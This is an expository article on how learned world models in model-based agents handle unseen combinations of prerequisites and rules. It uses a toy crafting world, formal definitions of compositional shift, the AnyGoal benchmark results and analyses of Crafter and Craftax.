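# How agents with learned world models generalise to new combinations of rules and prerequisites

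## World models, prerequisites and what counts as a new combination

An agent is a system that chooses actions to accomplish a task, and its environment is the world or simulator where it acts. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Such agents now play video games, move simulated robots and plan tasks in households described in text. Many of these tasks have prerequisites, such as getting a key before opening a door or gathering materials before making a tool. The question is how an agent that has learned such requirements one at a time handles a combination it never saw in training.

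The standard vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t, a full description of its configuration. The agent takes an action a_t, and a transition function T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) gives the probability of each possible next state. Often the agent receives only an observation, such as an image, which leaves part of the state hidden. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions based on what it has seen so far, and a reward measures its progress. The agent does not know T. Its world model is a function fitted to a record of past transitions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that people also use the term for video generators and for models that produce actions. Here it means only a learned predictor of what follows an action in a given situation.

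An agent produces an imagined rollout by repeatedly feeding the model's prediction back in as the next input, together with another action. A mistake at step two is therefore part of the input at step three.

An agent can use a world model in two ways. It can plan at the moment of decision, usually by model-predictive control, in which it tests candidate action sequences in the model, executes some or all of the best one, observes the result, and plans again. The planner in *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It draws 300 candidate sequences of 25 steps each, keeps the 30 whose predicted end states are nearest the goal, draws new candidates around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Alternatively, the agent can use reinforcement learning to train a policy on rollouts imagined by the model, and then act without planning. Planning requires heavy computation at every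 decision, whereas a trained policy does most of its computation beforehand. Both methods depend on the model's predictions for actions that nobody took in that situation, where the training data are thinnest.

The usual baseline is the recurrent latent model of the Dreamer family. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe its third version in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It is a latent world model, meaning that it predicts in a learned vector space. An encoder network compresses each image into a code z_t. A recurrent network keeps a running memory h_t, which it computes from the previous memory, code and action. Another network predicts z_t from h_t alone, before the image arrives, and training reduces the difference between the predicted code and the encoder's. Other parts of the model use h_t and z_t to predict the reward, predict whether the episode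 continues, and reconstruct the image. In imagined rollouts, the predicted code replaces the encoder's. Two more networks, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates future reward, learn from imagined rollouts of 16 steps. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor with no lookahead. One configuration of this system handled more than 150 tasks, and it learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present the later Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It uses a transformer and learned to collect diamonds from recorded data alone. Neither version stores "a diamond needs the right pickaxe" as a separate rule, and anything the model has learned about it is held in the same vectors as everything else on the screen.

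### A small crafting world

A toy example gives the remaining terms exact meanings. An agent has four actions, each of which obtains one item. It can gather wood from trees without needing anything first, build a table once it has wood, craft a pickaxe once it has wood and a table, and mine stone once it has a pickaxe. Trees and rock are always within reach, and the agent keeps everything it obtains, so four yes/no entries describe its progress.

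An action may have a prerequisite, a condition that must hold for its effect to occur (many papers say "precondition"). Mining changes the stone entry to yes, and its prerequisite is having a pickaxe. If an agent mines without one, nothing changes. Prerequisites are therefore already part of the transition function, which specifies the states in which an action doesn't have its usual effect.

The applicable actions in state s, written F(s), are those whose prerequisites hold in s. For an empty-handed agent, F(s) = {gather}. Having wood adds build, having the table adds craft, and having the pickaxe adds mine. *AGWM* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls an action structure-changing if it changes F. Gathering the first wood, building the table and crafting the pickaxe all qualify. Mining stone does not, because nothing in this world depends on stone. *AGWM* classes walking as an ordinary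 action that does not change F, which is correct only if standing next to the rock does not count as a prerequisite of mining. If it does count, F changes every few steps. Published figures on which actions are possible depend on choices like this one.

The crafting world also shows why good prediction, knowledge of F(s) and task success need separate measurements. A model can predict nearly every step correctly and still be wrong about F(s), because few steps unlock anything. An agent that knows F(s) exactly may never reach stone, because it can know that it is able to build a table without knowing that it should. An agent can also succeed with a poor model, because its planner needs only one sequence that works and may find one even if the model is wrong about most of the others.

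In a prerequisite graph, each node is an item, and each arrow runs from an item to something that requires it. In this example, the arrows run from wood to table, wood to pickaxe, table to pickaxe, and pickaxe to stone. The graph can't contain a cycle, because an item in a cycle would require itself. If several arrows point to an item, the agent needs all of the items they come from; a choice, such as "either an axe or a saw", needs extra notation. The frontier is the set of items that the agent lacks but whose prerequisites it has met. Here it holds one item at a time, first wood, then table, then pickaxe, then stone.

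Compositional depth is the number of prerequisite steps the agent must complete one after another to reach a goal. Stone has depth three because wood, table and pickaxe must come first, in that order. Zhang and colleagues rate a whole environment by its longest such chain. Adding flowers, sand and water that the agent can pick up at any time would make the crafting world bigger but not deeper.

For Craftax, a survival game with a large crafting system, Zhang and colleagues drew a graph with 15 nodes and 30 arrows. Fifteen yes/no items allow 2^15 = 32,768 joint states, and a learner that treats each joint state as a separate case has to learn them all. The 30 arrows represent every requirement among the items, an average of two prerequisites per item. A learner that considers each item with only its own prerequisites has far fewer cases to learn. An item with two prerequisites has four local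 situations: both met, neither met, only the first met, or only the second met. If every item had exactly two prerequisites, there would be 60 local situations in total.

The comparison slightly overstates the graph's advantage. The requirements themselves make many joint states unreachable (in the crafting world, four entries allow 16 states, but the agent can reach only five), and a graph leaves out where things are, how much of each the agent needs and what the screen will look like. Still, the gap between a few dozen facts and tens of thousands of cases is the only reason to hope for recombination. A learner that has the facts in separable form should handle joint states it has never visited.

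### Four kinds of novelty

"New" covers several different things in this literature, and they make very different demands on a world model.

The mildest test is a new map under the same rules. The trees may stand in the east instead of the west, but the agent can still make a table from wood. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such tests with a contextual Markov decision process, a family of environments in which each member is determined by a context, such as the random seed of a level. The agent trains on some contexts and is tested on others. The standard protocol for the Procgen games uses 200 generated levels for training and the full range of levels for testing. If the same generator produces both sets, the test levels are not out-of-distribution in the strict sense, because they could have appeared in training.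 An agent can do very well on these tests without having learned anything about how requirements combine.

A harder case pairs familiar states with familiar actions in a way that training did not, again under the same rules. Suppose the training data come from an expert who always picks a flower on the way to the first tree. In the test, the agent stands before the rock with a pickaxe but no flower. In training it had been without a flower and had held a pickaxe, but never both at once. Mining works as before, so a model with the right rule for stone needs no further information.

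Another kind of new combination changes which items require which. Suppose the pickaxe now needs only wood, stone still needs the pickaxe, and the table needs both wood and stone. The four items are the same, but the prerequisite graph and the dynamics are different. An agent that holds only wood and tries to craft gets nothing in the training world and a pickaxe in this one. Because the same state and action lead to different outcomes, no function of state and action alone can be right in both worlds. Skill at recombining old rules is therefore not enough, and the agent also has to be told the new rule or see it in effect.

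*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that receives observed transitions from the test environment as an extra input and uses them to work out the hidden rules, with its weights frozen. The test environments combine familiar mechanisms, such as rotated movement commands and bouncing off obstacles, in ways that did not appear in training. The model needs the observed transitions, but it also has to learn how to use them during pretraining. The gain in prediction accuracy from seeing 256 transitions rather than none was larger at the largest compute budget than at the smallest, by 34.5 percentage points in the MechanismGrid environment and 75.7 points in KeyDoor.

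A model can still use recombination indirectly if it has trained across many prerequisite graphs. If it receives the current graph as an input, it can treat a held-out rule combination as a new set of familiar arrows. If it receives only observed transitions, it can use what it knows about rules to narrow down the candidates. In the crafting world, for example, a single attempt to craft the pickaxe with wood and no table shows whether the table is needed. A model that saw one fixed graph throughout training has had no chance to learn either skill. "Zero-shot" evaluation, as Kirk and colleagues define it, forbids extra training or data from the test environments. An agent facing unannounced new rules can therefore rely only on what it finds out within the episode, and its policy needs a memory to do this.

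The last kind is a longer chain, which in its pure form contains only familiar steps. Suppose the agent starts some training episodes with nothing and ends with the table, and starts others with wood and the table and ends with stone. In the test, it starts with nothing and must get stone. Each step has occurred in training and only the length is new, so rollouts must stay accurate for longer and planning must look further ahead. Many tests of depth also include unfamiliar steps. If the chain continues from stone to iron and the agent has never seen iron, it could fail because the sequence is longer or because it has no evidence about what iron requires.

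Kirk and colleagues borrow two terms from research on language to describe some kinds of new combination. Systematicity means recombining known parts and rules, and productivity means going beyond the length seen in training. For example, stacking toy blocks in a new configuration is systematicity, and stacking more blocks than in training is productivity. Terms are used loosely elsewhere. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that some authors treat "combinatorial" and "compositional" generalisation as the same thing, though "compositional" may also cover chaining whole functions or tasks.

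### Compositional shift, formally

For the case of familiar states and actions in a new pairing, Nam and colleagues give an exact definition. (Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, had earlier given an algebraic one for worlds made of objects.) Describe the state by K factors z_1, …, z_K, such as the yes/no entries above or the position of a block. Let Z_k be the set of values that factor k takes anywhere in the training data, and A the set of actions that occur there. Let C_train be the set of complete combinations (z_1, …, z_K, a) that occur in training, and C_test the same for the test. Finally, let C× = Z_1 × … × Z_K × A be everything that one could assemble by mixing the familiar values freely. A compositional shift then meets three conditions:

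- T is the same in training and test.
- C_test lies inside C×, so no single value is new.
- C_test does not lie inside C_train, so some combination is new.

The first condition rules out rearranged requirements, and the second rules out iron. The third rules out a chain that is only longer, because all of its state-action pairs occurred in training. The definition applies to each step separately, so the length of the chain doesn't matter.

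Suppose that an expert in the crafting world gathers, builds, crafts, mines, and then keeps mining. Every entry of the state takes both values somewhere in that record and every action occurs, so C× has 16 × 4 = 64 members. Under the rules, the agent can reach only five of the 16 states, so only 20 state-action pairs can occur. The expert's record contains five of them, and the action succeeds in four of those five. In the other 15, the action changes nothing, either because a prerequisite is missing or because the agent already has the item. Almost all the evidence that prerequisites exist is therefore in the pairs that the expert never shows.

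This is a concrete case of Nam and colleagues' general point that accuracy on C_train does not determine what a predictor does on the rest of C×. "Mining gives stone" and "mining gives stone if the agent has a pickaxe" fit the expert's record equally well. If the expert always picks a flower before mining, "mining gives stone if the agent has a flower" fits too. In their experiments, current world models often failed on such recombinations.

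When does recombination succeed, then? Nam and colleagues prove a sufficient condition. Suppose that the next value of each factor k depends on only a few of the state and action entries, its local inputs. Suppose also that training has identified each of these local rules correctly on the inputs it covered, to within an error ε_k, and that the test presents every rule only with local inputs from that covered range. Then the error of the whole predicted state is at most the square root of ε_1² + … + ε_K², however unfamiliar the overall combination is. With 15 factors and an error of 0.01 on each, that comes to about 0.04. (In physical settings the rules may also switch between regimes, such as free motion and contact, and the model must be able to tell which regime it is in.)

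The two examples from the crafting world fail this condition in different ways. Mining with a pickaxe but no flower meets the coverage requirement, because stone depends on the pickaxe and the action, and training contained that pair. The model can still fail at identification if it wrongly treats the flower as one of the inputs. Mining without a pickaxe is a harder case because the local input itself never occurred in training, so there is no evidence about the outcome even if the model has identified exactly which entries matter. The model needs failed attempts in its data or an assumption built in from outside, such as that an item cannot appear before its prerequisites. Nam and colleagues present the result as conditional and do not claim that expert data suffice to identify the local rules.

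Outside toy worlds, the conditions can be met to varying degrees. Positions and angles are continuous, so almost every exact combination is new, and Nam and colleagues work with densities instead. They first check that the training data cover each group of factors separately, requiring among other things that at least 95% of test values fall where the training data are not too sparse. They then estimate how much the test set overlaps with the training data when all factors are considered together. The definition also applies to the underlying factors, not the images. A pickaxe and a missing flower may each be familiar even though the encoder has never processed an image that shows them together, so an agent that works from pixels can go wrong before its dynamics model makes any prediction.

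## Why ordinary world models misjudge unfamiliar combinations

The expert in the crafting world never mines before it has a pickaxe, and once it has one it does nothing except mine. Until it gets stone, its record therefore covers only two of the four situations that matter for the stone rule:

| | Agent mines | Agent does something else |
|---|---|---|
| No pickaxe | Not in the record (nothing would happen) | No stone |
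| Pickaxe | Stone | Not in the record (no stone would appear) |

This record fits the rule that mining always gives stone, which ignores the pickaxe prerequisite. It also fits the rule that stone appears once the agent has a pickaxe, whatever action it takes.

### Predicting the expert instead of the world

Nam and colleagues express the action-ignoring error in two equations. Let π(a | s) be the probability that whoever collected the data takes action a in state s. If one looks only at the states and forgets the actions, the next state follows with probability

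T^π(s_{t+1} | s_t) = ∫ T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a) π(a | s_t) da,

which is the true transition function averaged over the collector's habits. (With four actions, the integral is a sum.) A model T̂ can fit such data with

T̂(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ≈ T^π(s_{t+1} | s_t).

A world model can receive the action a_t as input but ignore it when predicting the next state. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the environment is deterministic, this model has zero training error, so more training on the same data can't reveal that it ignores the action.

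In the crafting world, the action-ignoring model predicts wood for an empty-handed agent, a table for an agent with wood, and so on, whatever the agent does. It predicts the correct outcome for all five state-action pairs in the expert's record, but for only 8 of the 20 that can occur. A model that ignores prerequisites predicts that every action yields its item. It is also correct for all five recorded pairs, and for 14 of the 20. A planner goes wrong with either model. In the action-ignoring model, every sequence of four actions ends with stone, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them. In the model that ignores prerequisites, mining immediately looks as good as any longer plan, and the planner may well choose it again after it fails.

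Video models of robot manipulation fail in the same way. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on near-expert data tend to predict a scene closer to success regardless of the action. They measure how much a dataset reveals about actions by a conditional mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state when the current state is already known. For the crafting expert this is zero, because the state already determines the action. For an agent that acts at random, it is about 0.65 bits per step, averaged equally over the five reachable states.

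Bateman and colleagues prove that this quantity is an upper limit on how much using the action can improve a model's predictions. They compute both the improvement and the limit on the same states and actions, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that predicts correctly outside its data because it has suitable built-in assumptions. But it implies that, on expert data alone, a model that uses the action may score no better than one that ignores it.

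*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves that a predictor without the candidate action as an input has an error that no training can remove when it is tested on freely chosen actions that differ in their effects. The training method can also let a predictor ignore an action it does receive. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) examines this problem in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), latent world models that learn to predict the encoder's code for a later observation. The encoder that supplies the target has access to a trajectory that already contains the action's effect, and the predictor can match that target without using its action input.

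### AnyGoal

Nam and colleagues built the AnyGoal benchmark to test how trained models perform when the goal changes but the physics stays the same. They train the models on expert data for four base tasks and test them on eight variants, with 400 episodes for each variant.

- In TwoRoom, an agent crosses between two rooms through a narrow gap. In TR-Route, it follows a triangular path instead.
- In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a fixed pose. Avoid-T sends the agent to a corner without touching the block, Stack-T requires the opposite rotation so that block and target form a plus, and Antigoal has the agent push the block away from the target.
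- In Insert-Peg, an arm puts a peg into a slot. Avoid-Peg moves the arm around the box without touching the peg, and Extract-Peg takes the peg out and places it elsewhere.
- In Cube, a gripper picks up a cube and places it. Cube-Hop moves and turns the gripper without moving the cube, and Cube-Diagonal has it grasp the cube by opposite edges.

Every group of factors had to pass a density check, a range check and a distance check. The range check required at least 99% of test values to lie between the training minimum and maximum. It was skipped for angles because they wrap around. The distance check required at least 95% of test values to be within the distance from the training average that covers 99% of training values, with allowance for correlations. All eight variants passed.

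The benchmark covers five models that work from images. LeWorldModel (LeWM), Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) and DINO-WM are JEPAs, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate future frames. Three other predictors get the true state from an oracle. AdaLN and Concat are transformers; AdaLN uses the action to adjust every layer, and Concat attaches it to the input. Toy-Drift is a small model related to DriftWorld. In each trial, the planner receives a goal state from 25 steps later in a recorded trajectory and has 50 steps to reach it. The table gives the rounded percentage of successful trials and marks contact-rich variants with an asterisk.

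| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | AdaLN (oracle) | Concat (oracle) | Toy-Drift (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (base) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| TR-Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Push-T (base) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 | 92 | 89 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Stack-T* | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 | 67 | 54 |
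| Antigoal* | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 | 81 | 76 |
| Insert-Peg (base) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 | 71 | 71 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 | 89 | 81 |
| Extract-Peg* | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 | 25 | 19 |
| Cube (base) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 | 21 | 25 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 | 58 | 79 |
| Cube-Diagonal* | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 | 11 | 19 |

When given the true state, all three predictors maintained or improved their success on every free-space variant but did worse on every contact-rich one. This is probably because movement through empty space follows nearly the same rule everywhere. The new position is the old one plus a displacement, so what a model learns while approaching the block still holds while moving away from it. But the effect of a push depends jointly on where the agent touches the block, how the block is turned and which way the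 agent moves, and an expert with one goal visits few of those combinations.

The near-perfect oracle scores on Avoid-T also show that training on expert data does not always make a model ignore actions. The oracle predictors learned from the same Push-T demonstrations as the image-based models. Unlike the toy expert's demonstrations, these real ones vary somewhat in similar states, which was evidently enough for the predictors to learn a rule as simple as free movement.

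LeWM fell from 85% to 27% on the same variant, although its predictor has the same design as the AdaLN model that reached 100%. Its trouble there comes mainly from what the encoder makes of the image. SMWM shares LeWM's encoder and predictor design, but its training also requires that the executed action be recoverable from two consecutive codes. It held its level on all four free-space variants. That is a promising sign for training that keeps action information, though SMWM also uses a shorter history and fell on all four contact-rich variants like most of the others. (IRASim solves so little of three base tasks that its results on their variants mean little.)

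Prediction error is often a poor guide to planning success. On Cube-Hop, the AdaLN predictor's one-step error was 14 times its error on the base task, yet its planning success rose from 30% to 95%. On TR-Route, DriftWorld's error fell to about 1% of the base level, while its success dropped from 90% to 73%. The error measure averages over every step of a recorded trajectory, but the planner needs only one workable action sequence, and many more sequences work in free space than during contact. Distances between predicted states can also mislead the planner, even when each prediction is close. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Cube-Hop requires no grasping, so some of the rise to 95% probably does not reflect generalisation.

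Error ratios can also be misleading. AdaLN's error on Stack-T was 476 times its base error, but the base error was only 0.000005, and its planner still succeeded in 71% of trials.

To look for the action-ignoring failure directly, Nam and colleagues kept a training state s fixed, replaced its recorded action a with each action a′ from a fixed set A_cf, and measured the average change in the model's internal representation φ:

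S(s) = (1/|A_cf|) Σ_{a′} ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

LeWM's predictions were less sensitive to the agent's action where the expert's goal dictates its behaviour, such as when the agent approaches the block in Push-T or carries the peg towards the slot. This matches the two equations, but it is a correlation, and low sensitivity isn't always an error. In the crafting world, three of the four actions change nothing for an agent that holds only wood, so a correct model should predict the same outcome for all three. A model that ignores prerequisites would predict different outcomes and so appear more sensitive than the correct one.

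AnyGoal tests movement and manipulation, and it has no crafting rules that require the agent to obtain one item to unlock another. Contact is a little like a prerequisite, since a push moves the block only if the agent touches it, but the percentages in the table can't be applied to tasks with tools and keys.

### What the sufficient condition assumes

Nam and colleagues' sufficient condition for successful recombination rests on four assumptions, which hold to very different degrees.

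They first assume that the state is complete and that the dynamics are the same in training and test, conditions their oracle experiments nearly satisfy. They also assume sparsity, meaning that the local rule for each part of the state has few inputs. Crafting fits this assumption well, since the next value of the stone entry depends only on its current value, the pickaxe and the action. Push-T fits it badly because, during contact, the block's next pose depends on the agent's position, the block's position and angle, and the action. That is nearly everything in the scene except the goal, so sparsity hardly reduces the combinations that training has to cover unless the model also works with relative positions.

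The next assumption is that the training data cover the inputs to each local rule, which the benchmark does not test. The authors checked factors in small groups and then all together, but not the particular set of inputs that each rule uses. They describe Cube-Diagonal as introducing a new kind of contact, so a low score there may reflect missing evidence rather than an inability to recombine what the model has learned.

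The strongest assumption is identification, meaning that training singles out the correct local rules. In the crafting record, this fails for a learner that prefers rules with few inputs. It will choose "stone if pickaxe" or "stone if mining", which each need one input, although the correct rule needs both. Observing an attempt to mine without a pickaxe, and some other action with one, would rule out both wrong rules without a new architecture.

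### Coverage as a remedy

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that coverage gaps are the primary cause of plausible but false predictions in world models. They trained a 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks and kept ten more for testing. They counted an action as ignored if shuffling the actions among the sequences in a batch raised the prediction error by less than a tenth.

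They also propose three warning signs that need no labels. The first is how much a predicted code changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. The second is how much a prediction keeps changing during the steps that generate it, and the third is how much predictions differ between random seeds. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these signs scored 0.87 to 0.89 at identifying ignored actions. The amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.80, so the signs are only modestly better than a crude indicator.

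Their easiest remedy is to sample the existing data differently. Long Atari episodes dominated the training set, so they gave each task, rather than each frame, an equal chance of being sampled. After this extra training, the ratio of shuffled to normal error rose by 0.29. For comparison, they also gave the dynamics model the same extra training with the old sampling and used the new sampling only for the image encoder and decoder. The ratio then rose by only 0.02, so the improvement came from the sampling and not from longer training.

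Resampling can only repeat what the data contain. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measured when it stops helping. They varied how often the data collector departs from its default action, and scored decisions by regret, scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. In a simulated block-pushing task with 5% departures, giving rare actions more weight lowered regret from 0.25 to 0.17. With 0.5% departures, regret stayed at about 0.72 regardless of the weighting. Collecting 300 new clips where coverage was missing lowered it to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for 300 more clips from the same collector. Reweighting still helped at 0.5% in two other settings, so there is no sharp cutoff. Among one model's decisions, image quality had almost no correlation with regret.

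New data help unequally too. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories for each of their ten unseen tasks and retrained the model. Planning scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Data used for retraining | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen where a warning sign is high | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
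| All of these together | 0.390 |

The planner did worse after retraining on idle or random behaviour than with no retraining. Human play gave clearly better predictions than expert data but the same planning score. Hansen and Wang attribute the equal scores to the planning tests, which stay close to goal-directed behaviour. Another reason may be that their planner starts its search from a policy that imitates the data, which helps when the data come from an expert. With only three test episodes per task, small differences mean little. Hansen and Wang also varied the data for only one architecture, so their results show that coverage matters a great deal but don't rule out an effect of architecture.

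Bateman and colleagues chose new data by rewarding actions whose consequences the existing data explain poorly. In Push-T, a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations and 500 such episodes predicted the arm's position during a weak policy's attempts as accurately as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. In a longer test, the two models predicted the block's position about equally well under the weak policy, but the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes did better when the policy pushed the block away from the goal. The method mostly improved predictions of the agent's own movement, which is the easier part of the task.

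Failed attempts are the useful data for learning prerequisites. An agent that holds only wood can cause two outcomes, a table or no change. If it builds half the time and gathers half the time, its action carries 1 bit of information about the outcome, which is the maximum, but it never tries to mine without a pickaxe. Picking among all four actions at random gives only 0.81 bits but includes that attempt. A dataset can therefore score perfectly on this measure of action influence and still lack the evidence for a particular rule.

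*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) takes a more direct approach in ALFWorld, a household environment described in text. Its training data start with 21,031 expert steps and add the results of eight other actions at each step, for a total of 189,279 examples. Some of those results read "Nothing happens." The extra actions come from the game's list of admissible actions, so the data still lack any action the list excludes. *From Word to World* (2025) likewise concludes that language models that predict text environments are robust only if their training covers enough varied behaviour.

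### Prerequisites in a value function

If coverage is what matters, an agent that makes its own mistakes should learn prerequisites even if it has no component designed to store them. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) offers some evidence from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, where an action does nothing unless its prerequisites are met. The agent has no world model. It learned a policy and a critic from reward over 10 billion steps.

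One experiment took states from just before the agent collected a diamond and removed the iron pickaxe, the diamond or both. The critic should value the state with both above the other three, and it did so in 95.6% of 3,483 cases. The same test for iron and the stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.7% of 6,567 cases. The method fails for ordinary stone because the critic treats a full inventory as a sign that few rewards remain. It typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wooden pickaxe than to one with stone alone. The agent still collected stone in every evaluation episode at that point in training.

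So a network can encode a prerequisite without a graph or a written rule. But Naderi and colleagues measured something narrower than a world model. The critic has learned that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together are worth more than either alone, which is different from predicting what happens if the agent tries to mine the diamond without the pickaxe. They also trained the agent once, under one fixed set of rules, and did not test it on any held-out rule combination.

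Even with the rule encoded, the agent collected a diamond in only 35% of 10,000 episodes. It ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava, which did not reduce its reward. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty for dying, that agent stopped walking into lava and collected diamonds more often.

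## What Crafter, Craftax, MiniHack and ALFWorld test

Researchers often study prerequisites in Crafter, the game in which Naderi and colleagues trained their agent, and in Craftax, MiniHack and ALFWorld. All four environments contain chains of requirements, but none of their standard protocols keeps a combination of rules out of training. An agent could therefore do very well on any of them without being able to recombine rules.

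### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter as a simpler and faster substitute for Minecraft. The agent moves around a 64 × 64 grid with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. It receives a colour image of the 9 × 7 cells around it, with its inventory drawn below, so it has to work out from the image whether it has a pickaxe. It must also eat, drink, sleep and survive attacks. An episode ends when the agent dies or after 10,000 steps.

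Crafter has 17 actions. Six craft tools, four place objects and four move the agent. The other three are sleeping, doing nothing and "do", which acts on whatever the agent is facing. Hafner lists a requirement for each action. To make a stone pickaxe, the agent needs wood and stone in its inventory and a table nearby. For an iron pickaxe, it needs wood, coal and iron in its inventory and a table and a furnace nearby.

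This list in effect defines the applicable actions F(s), but only coarsely. "Do" covers felling a tree, mining iron, drinking from a lake and hitting a zombie, which have different prerequisites. The list also includes walking, which requires flat ground ahead, so a model could predict F(s) quite well by learning where the obstacles are.

The longest chain runs from wood to table, wood pickaxe, stone, stone pickaxe, iron, iron pickaxe and diamond. Diamond therefore has a compositional depth of seven, with coal and a furnace as side branches. *AgentKit* (2024), which tests a language-model agent on the game, also puts the technology tree at seven levels.

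Crafter has 22 achievements, such as placing a table or defeating a zombie. The agent earns one point the first time it unlocks each of them in an episode, and it gains or loses a tenth of a point for every health point. Researchers report either the average reward, often as a percentage of 22, or a separate Crafter score. If s_i is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the score is

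S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1.

The logarithm gives rare successes a lot of weight. Raising the success rate for collecting diamonds from 0% to 1% adds 13 times as much to the sum as raising the rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95%. But an agent can score highly without finishing the longest chain. An agent that unlocked the other 21 achievements in every episode but never collected a diamond would score 81%.

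The agent has a budget of 1 million steps, and the success rates come from all the episodes it plays while training, with no separate test set. Each episode has a newly generated map, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. However, new maps are the mildest kind of novelty, because the technology tree is always the same.

During play, an agent sometimes faces a new combination of familiar rules, such as when it first has an iron pickaxe but no sapling. The protocol doesn't record which inventories an agent has had before, so nobody can separate these situations from the rest. An agent also earns the same point for a diamond whether it worked out the required tool beforehand or tried every tool until one worked.

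### Craftax-Classic and Craftax

Crafter is slow, so long training runs take a lot of computing time. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter rewritten for graphics processors that runs about 250 times faster. It also introduced a much larger game, called simply Craftax. The names are easy to confuse, but scores on the two games are not comparable.

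| | Crafter | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 | 17 | 43 |
| Image size in pixels | 64 × 64 | 63 × 63 | 110 × 130 |
| Alternative symbolic observation | None | 1,345 numbers | 8,268 numbers |
| Visible map in cells | 9 × 7 | 9 × 7 | 11 × 9 |
| Floors | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Achievements | 22 | 22 | 67 |
| Total reward for all achievements | 22 | 22 | 226 |

(The text of *Craftax* gives 65 achievements, but its list has 67, and those 67 add up to the stated maximum of 226.)

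Craftax-Classic follows Crafter's rules closely, but its maps come from a slightly different noise generator and it limits how many creatures can exist at once. The full Craftax game starts on a similar surface map and adds eight floors below it, with armour, spells, enchantments and 19 kinds of creature. Some prerequisites offer a choice, which a plain prerequisite graph can't express. For example, to defeat a fire elemental, the agent needs either magic or a suitably enchanted sword. Harder achievements earn up to eight points each, because early agents that earned one point for every achievement learned to stay out of the dungeons.

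Matthews and colleagues set two standard budgets for the full Craftax game, 1 million and 1 billion steps, both with symbolic observations. They state that their evaluation levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Levels differ in layout but share the same technology tree.

One rule does change between episodes. The game has potions in six colours, and it reshuffles their effects at the start of each episode, so the agent has to try them and remember the results. This is a small test of finding out a hidden rule, but no assignment of effects to colours is kept out of training. There are 720 possible assignments. Episodes usually last hundreds of steps, so a run of 1 billion steps contains at least a million episodes, and each assignment comes up more than a thousand times. Keeping a few dozen assignments out of training would make this a proper test of held-out rules.

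Craftax also supports larger changes. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write new training levels as programs, which can alter combat formulas or the conditions for unlocking the next floor. They do this to train a better agent for the ordinary game, which always takes up 20% of the simulation. The rules therefore vary in training but not in the test, which is the reverse of what a test of new rule combinations requires.

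### What world-model agents score

The best agent that Hafner tested on Crafter in 2021 was DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer. It scored 10.0% within 1 million steps and never collected iron. In the same number of steps on Craftax-Classic, the transformer world model in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) scored 27.91%, compared with a previous best of 19.4%. Its reward was 67.42% of the maximum, up from 53.20%.

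That model divides the image into 81 patches, aligned with the cells of the map, and gives each patch a code whose meaning stays constant during training. A familiar patch should therefore keep its code when the rest of the image is new, but the dynamics model must still predict correctly from new combinations of codes.

Crafter is hard to predict partly because of chance events that have nothing to do with prerequisites. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes a model that generates each imagined observation in three passes, because the game's randomness could otherwise lead it to sample parts that contradict each other.

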